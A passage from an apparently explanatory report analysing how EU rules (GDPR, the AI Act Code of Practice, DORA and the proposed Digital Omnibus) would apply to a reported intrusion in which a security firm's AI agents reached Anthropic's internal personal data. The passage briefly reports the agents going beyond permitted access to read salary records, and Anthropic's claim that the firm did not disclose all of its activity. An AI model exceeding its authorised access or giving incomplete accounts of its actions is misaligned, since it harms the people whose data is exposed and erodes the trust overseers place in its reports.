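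Costa (2026) points out in *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours cover only the search that succeeded. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

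The GDPR is the law most likely to apply to such facts. Names, work email addresses, salaries and account records are personal data, and some may concern people in the EU. Cathedral had permission to look for flaws, but not obviously to read salary records, so there is a good case that the access was unauthorised. Anthropic would then have had 72 hours to notify an authority, unless the access was unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. The 72 hours may have started when Anthropic's monitoring flagged the intruder, if staff understood by then what he could see.

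Whether there was a risk depends largely on how far Anthropic could trust Cathedral. The EDPB accepts that a breach is less dangerous if the data reached a known recipient who can be trusted to delete them. A security firm that reports its findings is a good example. But Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all of its activity, and if it believes this, it cannot rely heavily on what Cathedral says about the data. The press accounts mention no notification in Europe, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since companies seldom publicise notifications. If Anthropic did not notify, it may have had sound reasons to conclude that it didn't need to.

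As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic would also have had to consider Measure 9.3. Without stolen weights, it would have lacked the clearest ground for a report. Other serious cybersecurity breaches can qualify, because the word "including" makes exfiltration only one example, but Anthropic could reasonably say that contact details and HR files have little to do with the systemic risks the Code addresses. The breach must also involve the company's model. None of the accounts names the model behind Cathedral's agents. If it was Claude, the breach would clearly meet this condition, because Anthropic's own model helped to break into the company.

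The Code does not require a separate report for a "near miss", such as an intrusion that nearly reached the weights, but it asks signatories to include data on near misses when they report a related serious incident.

DORA does not bind Anthropic directly. A bank that uses Claude would need to find out whether its employees' details were among the exposed records, and it may have a contractual right to be told. If only a few work email addresses were exposed, the incident would be very unlikely to count as major for the bank under DORA.

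### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would let organisations report through a single entry point, a website that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. A firm would fill in one notification, and the system would pass the relevant parts to each authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six laws that the entry point would cover, and the AI Act is not among them. The six are the GDPR, DORA, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's rules on critical infrastructure and on electronic trust services.

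The proposal would also extend the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report to the data protection authority only if the risk to people is high. This is already the threshold for telling the people affected. The deadlines under DORA and NIS2 would stay the same, and processors would still have to tell controllers about every breach.

The best argument for the reform is that on Tuesday the people at the bank who know most about the intrusion have to describe it to two or more authorities, on different forms, while they are trying to stop it. Fewer minor reports would also let data protection authorities concentrate on serious ones. But the bank would gain less than the headlines suggest. Its first notice would still be due at 18:00 on Tuesday, and only the GDPR deadline would move, from Friday noon to Saturday noon. The bank would also still have to work out which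 laws apply, because they would share a reporting website but keep different thresholds.

Member states have questioned whether the entry point would be secure, whether it would work with their own systems, and whether its failure could stop reporting everywhere at once. The security concern is serious because the entry point would collect early reports of break-ins across Europe, some through flaws that have not been fixed, and these would be very useful to a hacker who stole them.

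The higher threshold would weaken oversight of model theft in particular. Suppose a company loses weights that may have memorised personal details, and decides that the risk to people is real but not high. Today it must notify the authority, which can ask how it tested the model. Under the proposal, the authority might never learn of the theft, and only the company would assess its tests. A common EDPB list of high-risk situations would help if it covered stolen models.

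The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) says the member states' position of 21 October 2026 also covers cyber reporting. Parliament has not yet settled its position, so the 96-hour deadline and the new threshold could still change. The entry point would open within 18 months of the law's entry into force, or 24 if the Commission needs longer, and the new GDPR rules would not apply until it opened. If the law entered into force in October 2027, companies would have to follow the present rules until at least the spring of 2029, unless ENISA finished early. Even under the new rules, a developer that lost its model weights would still report to the AI Office separately.
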